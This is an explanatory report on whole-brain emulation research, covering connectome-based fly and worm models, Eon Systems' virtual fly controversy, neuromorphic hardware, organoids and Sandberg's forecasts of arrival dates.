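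Better recordings would help, but they are scarce. Atanas and colleagues (2023) filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two images a second, and captured about 150 neurons in the head. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks, with no biological detail, on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the errors keep shrinking with more data as they did in that study, predicting two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. No simulation yet includes neuropeptides, which the worm relies on heavily.

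The lack of a digital worm after forty years is weaker evidence against emulation than it may seem, because for about half of that time nobody could switch a worm's neurons on with light, and the first large map of how signals actually travel between them dates from 2023. Attempts so far show that a wiring diagram and a handful of spot measurements are not enough, but nobody has tried with a full set of measurements. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating the neurons systematically to work out how each one responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, has argued for a dedicated institute because no single laboratory has all the skills required.

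### What the FlyWire map contains

The fruit fly map in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, known as FlyWire, contains 139,255 neurons and took about 33 person-years to proofread. Many of its more than 50 million synapses join the same pairs of neurons. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts 2.7 million connections after excluding those below a minimum strength. Modellers treat the number of synapses in a connection as a measure of how strongly one neuron affects another.

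An earlier version of the map had 127,978 neurons, because proofreaders had finished only about 80 percent of the optic lobes, which process vision. Most of the missing cells were light receptors in the eyes. Published descriptions of fly brain models give different totals because they use different versions of the map.

FlyWire also leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains tens of thousands of neurons that turn the brain's commands into leg and wing movements. Berg and colleagues (2025) have since released a map of about 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord.

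### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the earlier version of FlyWire into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the kind that most very large brain models use. Each one rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45, and has an input g that fades by

dg/dt = −g/τ.

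When a neuron fires, g in each receiving neuron jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

0.275 millivolts × the number of synapses,

upwards if the sending neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. Here τ is 5 milliseconds, and the corresponding figure for the voltage is 20, so the input fades faster than the voltage does. With these values, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 excitatory synapses. Weaker connections have to deliver several spikes close together.

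The team tuned only one number, the 0.275 millivolts. The synapse counts came from the map, the electrical properties came from earlier studies, and software that predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter determined whether the neuron was excitatory or inhibitory. Because the team tuned that number on the circuit that starts feeding, feeding is a slightly easier test for the model than anything else.

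A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then compared the model with living flies. In the largest test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved:

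| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95 percent, but predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 percent, because most of the types have no effect on the proboscis. Stronger evidence for the model is that it picked out 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues report 91 percent accuracy across all 164 predictions they could test, and 84 percent without this screen.

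Some of the predictions were new. The model predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, would suppress feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Biologists had thought that these neurons attracted flies to food. Both of the model's predictions held up when the team activated the neurons in living flies. This is better evidence than a match with known results, since nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the new ones.

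The team also tested the model on the grooming circuit, which they hadn't used for tuning. Flies clean their antennae when sensory neurons there detect a disturbance. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. But the model predicted that only the first group would activate it, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The second group also seems to excite three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, though nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

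The model's errors also point to what it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until an experimenter stimulates something, so a neuron that works by quieting others has nothing to quiet. The model therefore wrongly predicted that one such type, called Phantom, would have no effect on feeding. It also missed the role of a type called Usnea. When the team disabled a gene in the Usnea cells that neurons need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silent. The model has no neuropeptides, so this failure supports the view that chemistry matters as well as wiring.

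Shiu and colleagues' model falls just short of a minimal brain emulation because it gives all types of neuron the same electrical properties. It includes about 91 percent of the fly brain's neurons, which meets the 90 percent threshold for a whole brain in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* but not the 95 percent threshold in the later web version. The finished map would supply the remaining neurons, but not the background activity the model lacks. As of the 2025 report, nobody had simulated a whole fly brain in which every neuron was at least as active as it is in a resting fly.

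### Training a visual system to detect motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled less of the brain but tuned many more parameters. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, from the pathways that detect motion in the right eye's field of view. Most of the early visual neurons don't spike, so the model represents activity as smoothly changing voltages. This part of the brain consists of repeating columns, so the team pieced together the wiring around a typical column from partial maps and repeated it 721 times.

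The maps didn't show how quickly each neuron responds, its resting voltage or the strength of individual synapses. The team assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike, which reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers. They set these numbers by training the network to work out which way things were moving in film clips, as engineers train an AI system. They used no recordings of neural activity.

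The team compared the result with recordings from 26 earlier studies only afterwards. Taken together, the best models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds to light getting brighter or darker, which biologists had already established. They also identified the T4 and T5 cells, which are known to respond to motion in particular directions. The method needed both the detailed wiring and the task. When the team kept the wiring but chose the 734 numbers at random, the models predicted direction poorly. A model trained with information only about which types of cell connect also predicted neural activity poorly.

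Even the wiring and the task together didn't fully determine how the models' cells behaved. The team trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task. In real flies, a cell called T4c responds to upward motion. In some of the models it preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in others it had no preference. The upward group did best at the task, but its average error was less than half a percent below that of the downward group. A single recording from T4c would rule out the wrong groups and correct the models' predictions for two of the cells that feed into it. A few well-chosen recordings could therefore spare modellers from measuring every cell.

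The method also depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Biologists understand motion detection well enough to train a network on it. For a region involved in memory or decision-making, they would have to guess the task, and a network trained on the wrong task might perform well for reasons unrelated to how the brain works.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, co-founder of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly next to an animation of its brain activity. The fly walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), and millions of people saw the claim.

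A technical account followed in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team, which includes Shiu, had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. The two run in a loop:

1. Something happens to the virtual body. For example, sugar touches a leg or imaginary dust lands on the antennae, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
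2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and translates it into simple commands, such as how fast to walk and which way to turn.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The neurons in step 3 are mostly descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than a thousand of them. Eon picked a handful whose roles biologists already knew: DNa01 and DNa02 for turning, oDN1 for walking forwards, and a few others for grooming. It used MN9 for eating. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body.

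None of these neurons moves a leg directly. Eon Systems left out the nerve cord and instead used controllers already trained to imitate real flies. When oDN1 becomes active, the walking controller determines where all six feet go. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

Eon also fed activity from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model into the brain model, but the company calls this activity "decorative" because it has little effect on the virtual fly's behavior. The fly doesn't flee from approaching objects, and it has no hunger, hormones or ability to learn. According to the account, the demonstration should not be taken as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

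### How much the brain model contributed

The caution in the technical account didn't satisfy people who had seen the original claim. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to announce an uploaded fly "unless you had damn good evidence". Mindplex reported that he later accused Eon of trying to steal the credit from the scientists who will one day really upload one.

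The most detailed criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the virtual body hides the brain model's mistakes. The walking controller turns almost any command into a tidy step, so viewers can't tell a good signal from a bad one. The surroundings are also simple, with perhaps only one sensible action at each moment. Carboncopies also says the lit-up neurons in the video belong to the visual model, while Shiu and colleagues' model directs the body. If so, the video did not show the activity that made the fly groom.

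A short script could probably have produced much the same video with three rules: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary artificial neural network to make another virtual fly walk, fly and steer through winding trenches without using a connectome.

This argument shows that the video is poor evidence, but the brain model may still have affected the behaviour. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test suggests that the real wiring matters at least for MN9. Eon could extend that test to the whole demonstration by running the same body with a shuffled connectome, then with the three-rule script, and measuring how much the behaviour changed. Its account includes no such comparison. Shiu and colleagues had already simulated both feeding and grooming without a body, so Eon's contribution was to close the loop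 between the brain model and a body.

Andregg told The Verge that he sees different levels of uploading, which is reasonable, since emulations also vary in detail. But if a simplified model that contains real wiring is a partial upload, then Shiu and colleagues had made one in 2024, before anyone attached a body, and Eon's announcement was not much of a milestone. Most people also take "upload" to mean a copy of a particular animal. FlyWire comes from one fly, but the demonstration didn't test whether the model shares any trait that set her apart from other flies.

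### Tests for a real fly emulation

Carboncopies wants to judge a fly emulation by its internal activity, both during a task and when the fly is idle. One test would use the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. A whole-brain model should produce the same moving patch without anyone programming it in. Shiu and colleagues mention that a similar model of this circuit has already produced this pattern, so the test may be feasible.

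A second kind of test would extend the experiments on feeding to the rest of the brain. Researchers would silence or activate neurons in the model, record its predictions, and then do the same in living flies. The brain's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion possible pairs, but only about 0.01 percent of these are connected (Pospisil and colleagues, 2024), which leaves around two million. That is still a huge number of experiments, but researchers could test a random sample.

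An emulation should also change its behaviour in response to hunger and experience, as a fly does. Flies often prefer cooler places when hungry and warmer ones when well fed, and males remember being rejected by females. Eon's fly could not change in either way, because nothing in its brain model represents hunger and its synapses never change.

Walking would be a much better test if the model included the nerve cord. The map of the male fly now makes this possible in principle. If the cord's wiring made the legs move in the right order, without a trained controller correcting the signals, a simple script could no longer explain the result.

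The hardest test would be to copy an individual fly. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right. Researchers could measure a fly's preference, map its brain, build a model from the map, and have someone who doesn't know the preference predict it from the model. One correct prediction could easily be luck, but ten out of ten would happen by chance only about once in a thousand attempts. The first fly connectome cost more than $40 million, so at that price the ten maps alone would cost over $400 million.

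There is no agreed pass mark for any of these tests. Carboncopies is developing a public Brain Emulation Challenge to compare methods. Eon says it is drafting its own framework for describing how faithful an emulation is, and will ask for comments. A company has an interest in how lenient its framework is, so an independent standard would be more credible.

### Eon's plan for a mouse

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Two years from the fruit fly demonstration would be early 2028. The main American programme expects to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by that year, and even the more optimistic E11 Bio was aiming for a complete map around the end of 2029. Eon could run a mouse-sized model sooner by generating the connections from statistical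 rules, but that would not meet the minimum for an emulation.

Andregg called scanning a human brain "a known engineering problem" and said the biggest uncertainty was modelling the neurons. Research on the worm supports the second point, since its wiring has been known for forty years and researchers still can't say how most of its neurons respond. The fly project started with a finished connectome, a tested brain model, a ready-made body and decades of research into what particular descending neurons do. Eon would have to start on the mouse without a connectome.

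## Could chips, trained models or living tissue get there another way?

A company without a mouse connectome might look for a route that doesn't need one. Engineers run spiking networks on neuromorphic chips, neuroscientists train artificial neural networks to predict recorded brain activity, and biologists grow living neurons in the laboratory. All three are already useful, but none looks likely to produce an artificial brain sooner than scanning and modelling would, and a brain built on chips would still need a wiring diagram.

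### How neuromorphic chips save energy

A neuromorphic chip divides the work among many small cores. Each core keeps the data for its own neurons close by, so the chip uses less energy moving data than an ordinary processor does. When a neuron fires, its core sends the cores that hold the receiving neurons a short message containing little more than that neuron's address. Engineers call this event-driven computing. It saves energy because silent neurons send no messages, so much of the saving disappears when neurons fire often.

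Three of the largest designs have these capacities:

| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (Intel) | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion |
| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang University) | 960 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion |
| SpiNNaker2 (Dresden University of Technology) | about 35,000 | about 5 billion | depends on the software |

Intel delivered Hala Point to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. It is about the size of a microwave oven, draws at most 2,600 watts and, according to Intel, can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a brain. Zhejiang University in China unveiled Darwin Monkey in August 2025, five years after its predecessor, Darwin Mouse, which had 120 million neurons. The SpiNNaker2 figure is the design capacity of the full machine, at about 1,000 neurons for each of its five million small processors. Sandia's SpiNNaker2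 system, installed in 2025, is much smaller and handles about 175 million neurons.

Darwin Monkey uses about 2,000 watts, or about a millionth of a watt per neuron. Forty-three such machines would match the human neuron count and use 86 kilowatts, which is very little for a supercomputer but far more than the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses.

### More neurons than a mouse, but not enough synapses

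Hala Point can hold 16 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but not as many synapses. A mouse brain has at least 210 billion synapses, estimated from its volume and the usual density of 500 million per cubic millimetre. That is more than Hala Point can store and far more than Darwin Monkey's stated capacity. With all their neurons in use, Hala Point has room for only about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, while real neurons have thousands.

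A real connectome takes up even more chips than these averages suggest. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), a team at Sandia loaded the FlyWire map of the fruit fly brain onto the type of chip that Hala Point uses. The fly's 140,000 neurons took up 12 chips, which have a nominal capacity of 12 million neurons. Real brains have irregular wiring, and neurons with very many connections run into the memory limits of individual cores. If other brains used the chips as inefficiently, all of Hala Point would hold about 13 million neurons, less than a fifth of a mouse brain.

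The same experiment is also the best argument for these chips. The fly model ran orders of magnitude faster on them than on conventional hardware, and the advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. If researchers had a mouse connectome, a larger neuromorphic machine might well be the cheapest way to simulate it.

To count as a brain emulation, though, a model on a chip has to meet the same conditions as one on a supercomputer, including an accurate connectome. Zhejiang University said Darwin Monkey had run preliminary simulations of several animals' brains, including a macaque's, but nobody has a macaque connectome, so that model can't have followed one. Intel doesn't intend Hala Point for modelling brains, and both machines are more immediately useful for running AI programs cheaply.

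### Networks trained on recordings

Researchers can model neural activity without knowing any anatomy. They show an animal films, record its neurons, and train an artificial neural network to predict the recordings from the films. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the recordings. The researchers then test the network on films not used in training.

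The best-known model of this kind, which Eric Wang and colleagues published in Nature in April 2025, covers part of the mouse visual cortex. It is a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to new cases. Its training data were recordings of about 135,000 neurons, according to The Transmitter. The Ticker, a student newspaper in New York, reports more than 900 minutes of activity from eight mice watching action films such as Mad Max.

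The network has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eyes to estimate what the animal saw. Another adjusts for running and pupil size, because visual neurons respond differently when a mouse is active or alert. A large core, shared across mice, extracts features of the film, and a final part identifies which of those features drive each neuron. To add another mouse, the team keeps the core fixed and fits only the other three parts, which takes much less data than training a new network.

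Earlier models could predict responses only to the kinds of images they were trained on, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). Wang and colleagues' model learned from films but also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns. It could also predict some of a neuron's anatomy, such as its cell type, which the team checked against the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. This might help people who want to scan brains, since they need to know how structure relates to function. Andreas Tolias, who led the work, wants to run many experiments on the model and then repeat the most promising ones in real animals.

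The model is very incomplete as a brain. Its 135,000 neurons come from several mice and would make up only about 0.2 percent of one mouse's brain. Its units don't spike, and their connections came from training rather than anatomy. It also only produces activity in response to a film. In the terms used here, it is a good simulation of one brain area.

Researchers at York University in Canada tested how closely such models resemble the brain internally, using a method they called reverse predictivity testing, according to WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026). They used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 pictures in other styles. They could generally predict the responses of real neurons from the features inside AI models, but predicting the models' features from the neurons worked much less well for many of the features.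 The models were apparently getting the right answers partly by means that the recorded neurons don't share. An emulation would have to match the brain more closely, because its internal causes are supposed to be the same.

To become an artificial brain, a trained model would need to cover the regions that make decisions and control movement as well as those that process vision. It would also have to keep running from its own activity, steer a body and respond correctly when an experimenter silences some of its neurons. Tolias's group is moving in this direction. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes networks with about a billion adjustable numbers, trained on neural activity, vision and behaviour together. But researchers can record only a little over 1 percent of a mouse's neurons at once, and a network can't learn to predict neurons that nobody has recorded.

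### Stanford's plan for a human brain

Models of the human brain have to rely on much coarser data. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduced Meta's TRIBE v2, which predicts brain scans from video, sound and language. Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, from 720 people. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* reports that the model often matched the typical response better than any one person's scan did. This means it is good at predicting an average brain, but copying a particular person would require the differences that averaging removes.

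Meta is also paying for more data through its Digital Brain Project, which has given nine research groups $500,000 each to record people's brain activity. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation (2026) in Paris coordinates the project.

The similarly named Stanford Digital Brain Project is a separate and more intensive effort. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported its launch on 2 November. The team wants to record roughly 100 people for a total of about 14,000 hours over five years. That would be about 140 hours per person, around a hundred times the average for TRIBE v2. The main donors are the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, and Stanford won't disclose the sum.

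The team will scan volunteers with two machines that make up for each other's weaknesses. A very strong MRI scanner can locate activity to about a millimetre but is slow. A wearable helmet measures the tiny magnetic fields that neurons produce, to the millisecond, but is poor at locating their source. Nine days after the launch, Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone.

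The plan has ten rounds of experiments, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team will test its model on conditions left out of training and on other laboratories' data, and will compare it with simpler models. It will also release its data and models to other researchers.

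The most ambitious part of the plan is the super-resolution modelling hypothesis, set out in *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) by the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, which runs the project. The hypothesis is that a model required to match both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, would reveal activity in finer detail than either machine can, rivalling recordings from implanted electrodes.

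One good reason for doubt is that the magnetic recordings don't remove the ambiguity of MRI scans, since different currents inside the head can produce the same field outside it. Another is that volunteers use the two machines one after the other, so the model can line up responses to the same film, but not a stray thought that occurred in only one session.

The hypothesis could still be partly right. In the fruit fly, modellers used wiring and a task to infer a lot about neurons they hadn't recorded, though some cells remained undetermined. Stanford's model will have the task and the scans but no wiring at that level. Some people with epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, so the team could compare its fine-grained predictions with recordings from them. Success would be surprising, and it would be valuable even if the predictions held only at a much coarser scale than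 single neurons.

The Transmitter reported at the project's launch that questions remained about its scientific usefulness and feasibility. Neuroscientists also disagree about the whole approach. On 11 November, The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covered a published exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity can also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. They may be right about prediction, but the York result suggests that better prediction needn't make the inside of a model more brain-like, which matters for an artificial brain.

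### Twins for individual patients

The Human Brain Project's "digital twins" of people with epilepsy are a different kind of model, usually built from equations for the average activity of each brain region. The patient's scans determine the links between regions and some of the model's parameters. Each twin serves one narrow purpose, and a surgeon can judge it by whether patients do better.

Stanford's network starts with recordings from many people and has to predict responses to almost anything they see or do. A model trained across 100 people wouldn't be a twin in the University of Warwick team's sense until someone fitted it to one person and kept it up to date. The project also has medical aims. Daniel Yamins, a Stanford professor involved in it, told Chan he wants to know where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. That is harder than predicting responses to films, because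 a model can learn what usually happens in a brain without learning what would happen if a doctor changed something.

### Neurons that played Pong

Living neurons don't need to be modelled with equations, but it is difficult to get them to organise themselves into something useful. The best-known attempt is by the Australian company Cortical Labs and its academic partners, in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan and colleagues, 2022).

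The team grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a flat layer on a chip covered in electrodes. Eight electrodes delivered pulses that signalled where the ball was in a simplified, one-player version of the video game Pong. The position of the active electrodes showed the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate showed how near it was. The team used neural activity in other areas of the chip to move the paddle up or down, depending on where the neurons were more active.

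If the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes gave a brief, regular burst. If it missed, the cells received four seconds of random stimulation. This feedback was based on a theory that neurons act to make their inputs more predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should learn to avoid missing.

To find out whether feedback was responsible for any learning, the team varied what happened after a miss:

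| Condition | After a miss | Did play improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | Four seconds of random stimulation, then a new ball | Yes |
| Silent | Four seconds without stimulation, then a new ball | No |
| No feedback | The ball bounced back and play continued | No |

The team also ran the game with cells that received no information about the ball, and with no cells at all. With full feedback, rallies were longer in the last 15 minutes of a 20-minute session than in the first five, but still typically lasted only a hit or two.

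These controls are good evidence that the cells adapted to the feedback, but they don't establish the theory about predictability. A burst of noise after each miss might simply knock the network out of its current state until it happens to settle into one that misses less often, which would still be a simple kind of learning.

Much of the later argument was about the word "sentience" in the title. Kagan and colleagues defined it as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. By that definition, a thermostat that learned a household's habits might qualify. Most people take the word to mean the ability to feel, which the experiment didn't measure. Balci and colleagues (2023) objected in the same journal that the results didn't justify claims of sentience or intelligence. In reply, the Pong team defended its definition and called for agreement on terms. The critics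 were right about the title, but their objection doesn't affect the evidence that the cells adapted.

Cai and colleagues (2023) used an organoid instead of a flat culture. They turned recordings of eight people speaking Japanese vowels into patterns of electrical pulses and sent them into the organoid. Ordinary software then learned to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. Accuracy rose from about 51 to 78 percent over two days of training, but it did not rise when the team gave the tissue a drug that blocks plasticity, so the organoid contributed to the improvement.

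### Blood supply, size and age

To count as an artificial brain, a system made of living tissue would need distinct regions with the right connections between them, senses, something to control, and lasting memories. The largest structures so far are fused organoids. Kim and colleagues (2025) joined four organoids in a row to imitate the pathway that carries sensations from the skin to the cortex. The four had about four million cells in total, and a human brain has more than 20,000 times that number in neurons alone.

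What stops organoids from growing much larger is mainly the lack of blood. Most neurons in a brain are within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a blood vessel. In an organoid, oxygen has to soak in from the surface, and the cells use it up on the way. For a ball of tissue that consumes oxygen evenly, the largest radius at which the centre still gets some is

R = √(6DC/Q),

where D is how fast oxygen spreads through the tissue, C is its concentration at the surface and Q is the rate at which cells consume it. With typical values (D = 2 × 10^−9 m²/s, C = 0.2 mol/m³, and Q = 0.026 mol/m³ per second, as in an adult brain), R is about 0.3 millimetres. At the average density of a human brain, such a ball would hold about 8,000 neurons.

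Real organoids can reach several millimetres, partly because young tissue consumes less oxygen, but the cells in the middle often die. Doubling the width takes four times as much oxygen at the surface. Laboratories can keep organoids alive by cutting them into thin slices, but this doesn't help to grow larger ones. The lasting solution would be a working network of blood vessels, and nobody has yet built one that could supply tissue the size of a brain.

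Biologists can avoid the problem by transplanting organoids into an animal, which supplies them with blood. Revah and colleagues (2022) transplanted human organoids into newborn rats, where they grew to fill about a third of one side of the brain. Their neurons became about six times larger than those left in a dish. The team trained some of the rats to lick for water when light activated the human cells.

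Stanford researchers have since gone further, according to BNT's *Учени трансплантираха върху мишки човешка мозъчна тъкан, отгледана в лабораторни условия*, a Bulgarian news report based on Reuters. They put human brain tissue into mice they had genetically altered to develop without a cortex or hippocampus. The transplants formed working networks and connected with the rest of the nervous system. When the researchers deprived the animals of oxygen, the human cells were severely damaged and the mice had trouble moving, unlike ordinary laboratory mice. Such work has a medical purpose. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) presents a new way of growing human brain tissue as a means of studying disorders that arise before birth. It is limited as a route to an artificial brain because the tissue depends on a living mouse for its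 blood, its senses and most of its body's control, and the mouse's skull limits how large the tissue can grow.

Even with a perfect blood supply, the tissue would take a long time to mature. Gordon and colleagues (2021) found that human organoids needed 250 to 300 days, about the length of a pregnancy, to reach patterns of gene activity seen around birth. Human brains keep developing for about two decades after birth, with constant input from a body and other people. Unless biologists find a safe way to speed this up, a laboratory that solved the blood supply problem in 2050 might wait until about 2070 for its first adult brain.

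## What arrival dates have been forecast, and how were they reached?

Published dates for the first emulation of a human brain range from the middle of this century to well into the next. The most detailed calculation, by Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, centres on 2064. The typical neuroscientist in the largest survey expects it in about 2125. The two figures are closer than they look, because Sandberg's assumes emulation is possible, while the neuroscientists could answer "never".

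### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) sets four conditions for emulating a human brain: a computer that can run a brain in enough detail, a project that can afford that computer, a scanner that can capture a whole human brain in the same detail, and neuroscientists who know how to turn the scan into a working model.

His program draws each unknown at random from a range he considered plausible, calculates the resulting arrival date, and repeats this 100,000 times. The estimated probability of an emulation by a given year is the share of runs in which one arrives by then.

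| Unknown | Range |
|---|---|
| Level of detail needed | Centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, give or take about one level |
| Computing power needed | Follows from the level of detail |
| Money for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with small and large budgets equally likely on a logarithmic scale |
| Future price of computing | A curve fitted to a random resample of past prices, which eventually levels off |
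| Start of serious work on scanning | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
| Time until scanning works | Around 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time until scans can become models | Much wider, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

In each run, computing is ready in the first year t for which

M(t) × B ≥ C,

where M(t) is the computing power that a dollar buys, B is the budget and C is the power a brain needs. The emulation arrives once computing, scanning and understanding are all ready, so the slowest of them sets the date.

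In a made-up run, the program draws level 5, which takes 10^22 operations a second by the roadmap's printed figure, and a budget of $10 million. Each dollar must then buy 10^15 operations a second, which this run's price curve reaches in 2061. Work on scanning starts in 2026 and succeeds in 2038, and neuroscientists can interpret the scans by 2054. The emulation therefore arrives in 2061, when computing becomes cheap enough. With a budget of $1 billion, each dollar would have to buy only 10^13 operations a second. If that happened in 2049, the emulation would arrive in 2054, when the scans can be interpreted, and spending more on computers would not bring it forward.

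Of the runs that produce an emulation, 2.4 percent do so before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Computing is the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

How much warning people would get depends on whether computing, scanning or neuroscience comes last. If computing does, emulations of small animals would show that the method works years before a human emulation became affordable. If neuroscience does, success could come suddenly after decades of little apparent progress, during which computers would have kept getting cheaper. In a quarter of the runs where scanning or neuroscience comes last, $1 million buys billions of human emulations on the day the first one becomes possible, though Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take that result.

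### How well the inputs have aged

Sandberg says his predictions deserve "a great deal of salt", since the inputs are mostly his own guesses. Two of the guesses look doubtful twelve years later.

Computing power probably matters less than the model implies. Existing supercomputers can already run 86 billion point neurons, so computing power is likely to determine the arrival date only if an emulation needs much more detailed neuron simulations.

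The guess about scanning looks too hopeful. If the work is equally likely to start in any of the 30 years, the average date for a scanner that can capture a whole human brain is about 2041, but Wellcome's experts recommended only a complete mouse connectome as a goal for roughly 2033 to 2038. The model also leaves out the cost of scanning. Schons expects the first human map to cost about $100 billion, a hundred times the maximum Sandberg's program can spend on computers.

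These two errors push the date in opposite directions, so correcting both could leave it near 2064 or move it by decades.

Sandberg also writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it takes more than 10^27 MIPS (million instructions per second), which he describes as roughly the level of proteins. The roadmap's figure for proteins is 10^26 operations a second, or 10^20 MIPS, so Sandberg's figure is ten million times higher. This may just be a mistake with units in the text. If the program has the same error, its computing requirement is far too high and its dates are too late.

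### 2059 or 2064?

Some accounts of Sandberg's model give a median of 2059 and others give 2064. Both are right, because he changed the price data between versions:

| Version | Price of computing | Runs in which computing never gets cheap enough | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | Data from Nordhaus (2001), levelling off | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
| 1.2 | Data from Koh and Magee (2006), levelling off | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
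| 1.2, Appendix B | Steady exponential, never levelling off | None | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

The percentages for the dates count only successful runs. A catalogue abstract of Sandberg's paper gives 2064, which matches version 1.2 and is the figure to cite.

Version 1.2 gives later dates than the earlier versions but is more optimistic overall. In the earlier versions, only 49 percent of runs ever produce an emulation, and half of those do so by 2059, so the overall chance of an emulation by then is about 25 percent. In version 1.2, the overall chance by 2064 is 40 percent. Comparing only the median dates makes version 1.2 look more pessimistic, because the medians exclude runs that fail.

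*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) wrongly credits the 50 percent chance by 2064 to the 2008 roadmap. The figure comes from the 2014 model. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers then checked it. The roadmap gives no probabilities, only a table of the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough computing for each level of detail. The date closest to 2064 in that table is 2063, for a model that tracks where protein complexes sit inside each cell.

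The roadmap's table estimates when a $1 million computer could emulate a human brain. For a model built from spiking neurons, the date is 2019 on the trend in supercomputers and 2042 on the trend in ordinary computers. For detailed electrical models, the dates are 2033 and 2068. A project with $1 billion could start 11 or 19 years sooner, which is probably why Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical models are enough. The 2019 forecast was wrong, since a human-sized spiking model still needs thousands of graphics processors, which cost far more than $1 million.

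### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson liked Sandberg's attempt but objected to its price curve. Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve, on which computing gets cheaper quickly, then slowly, then not at all. In the version Hanson read, prices were close to their floor by about 2040. The model also caps the budget, so in any run where the price levels off too high, nobody ever builds an emulation.

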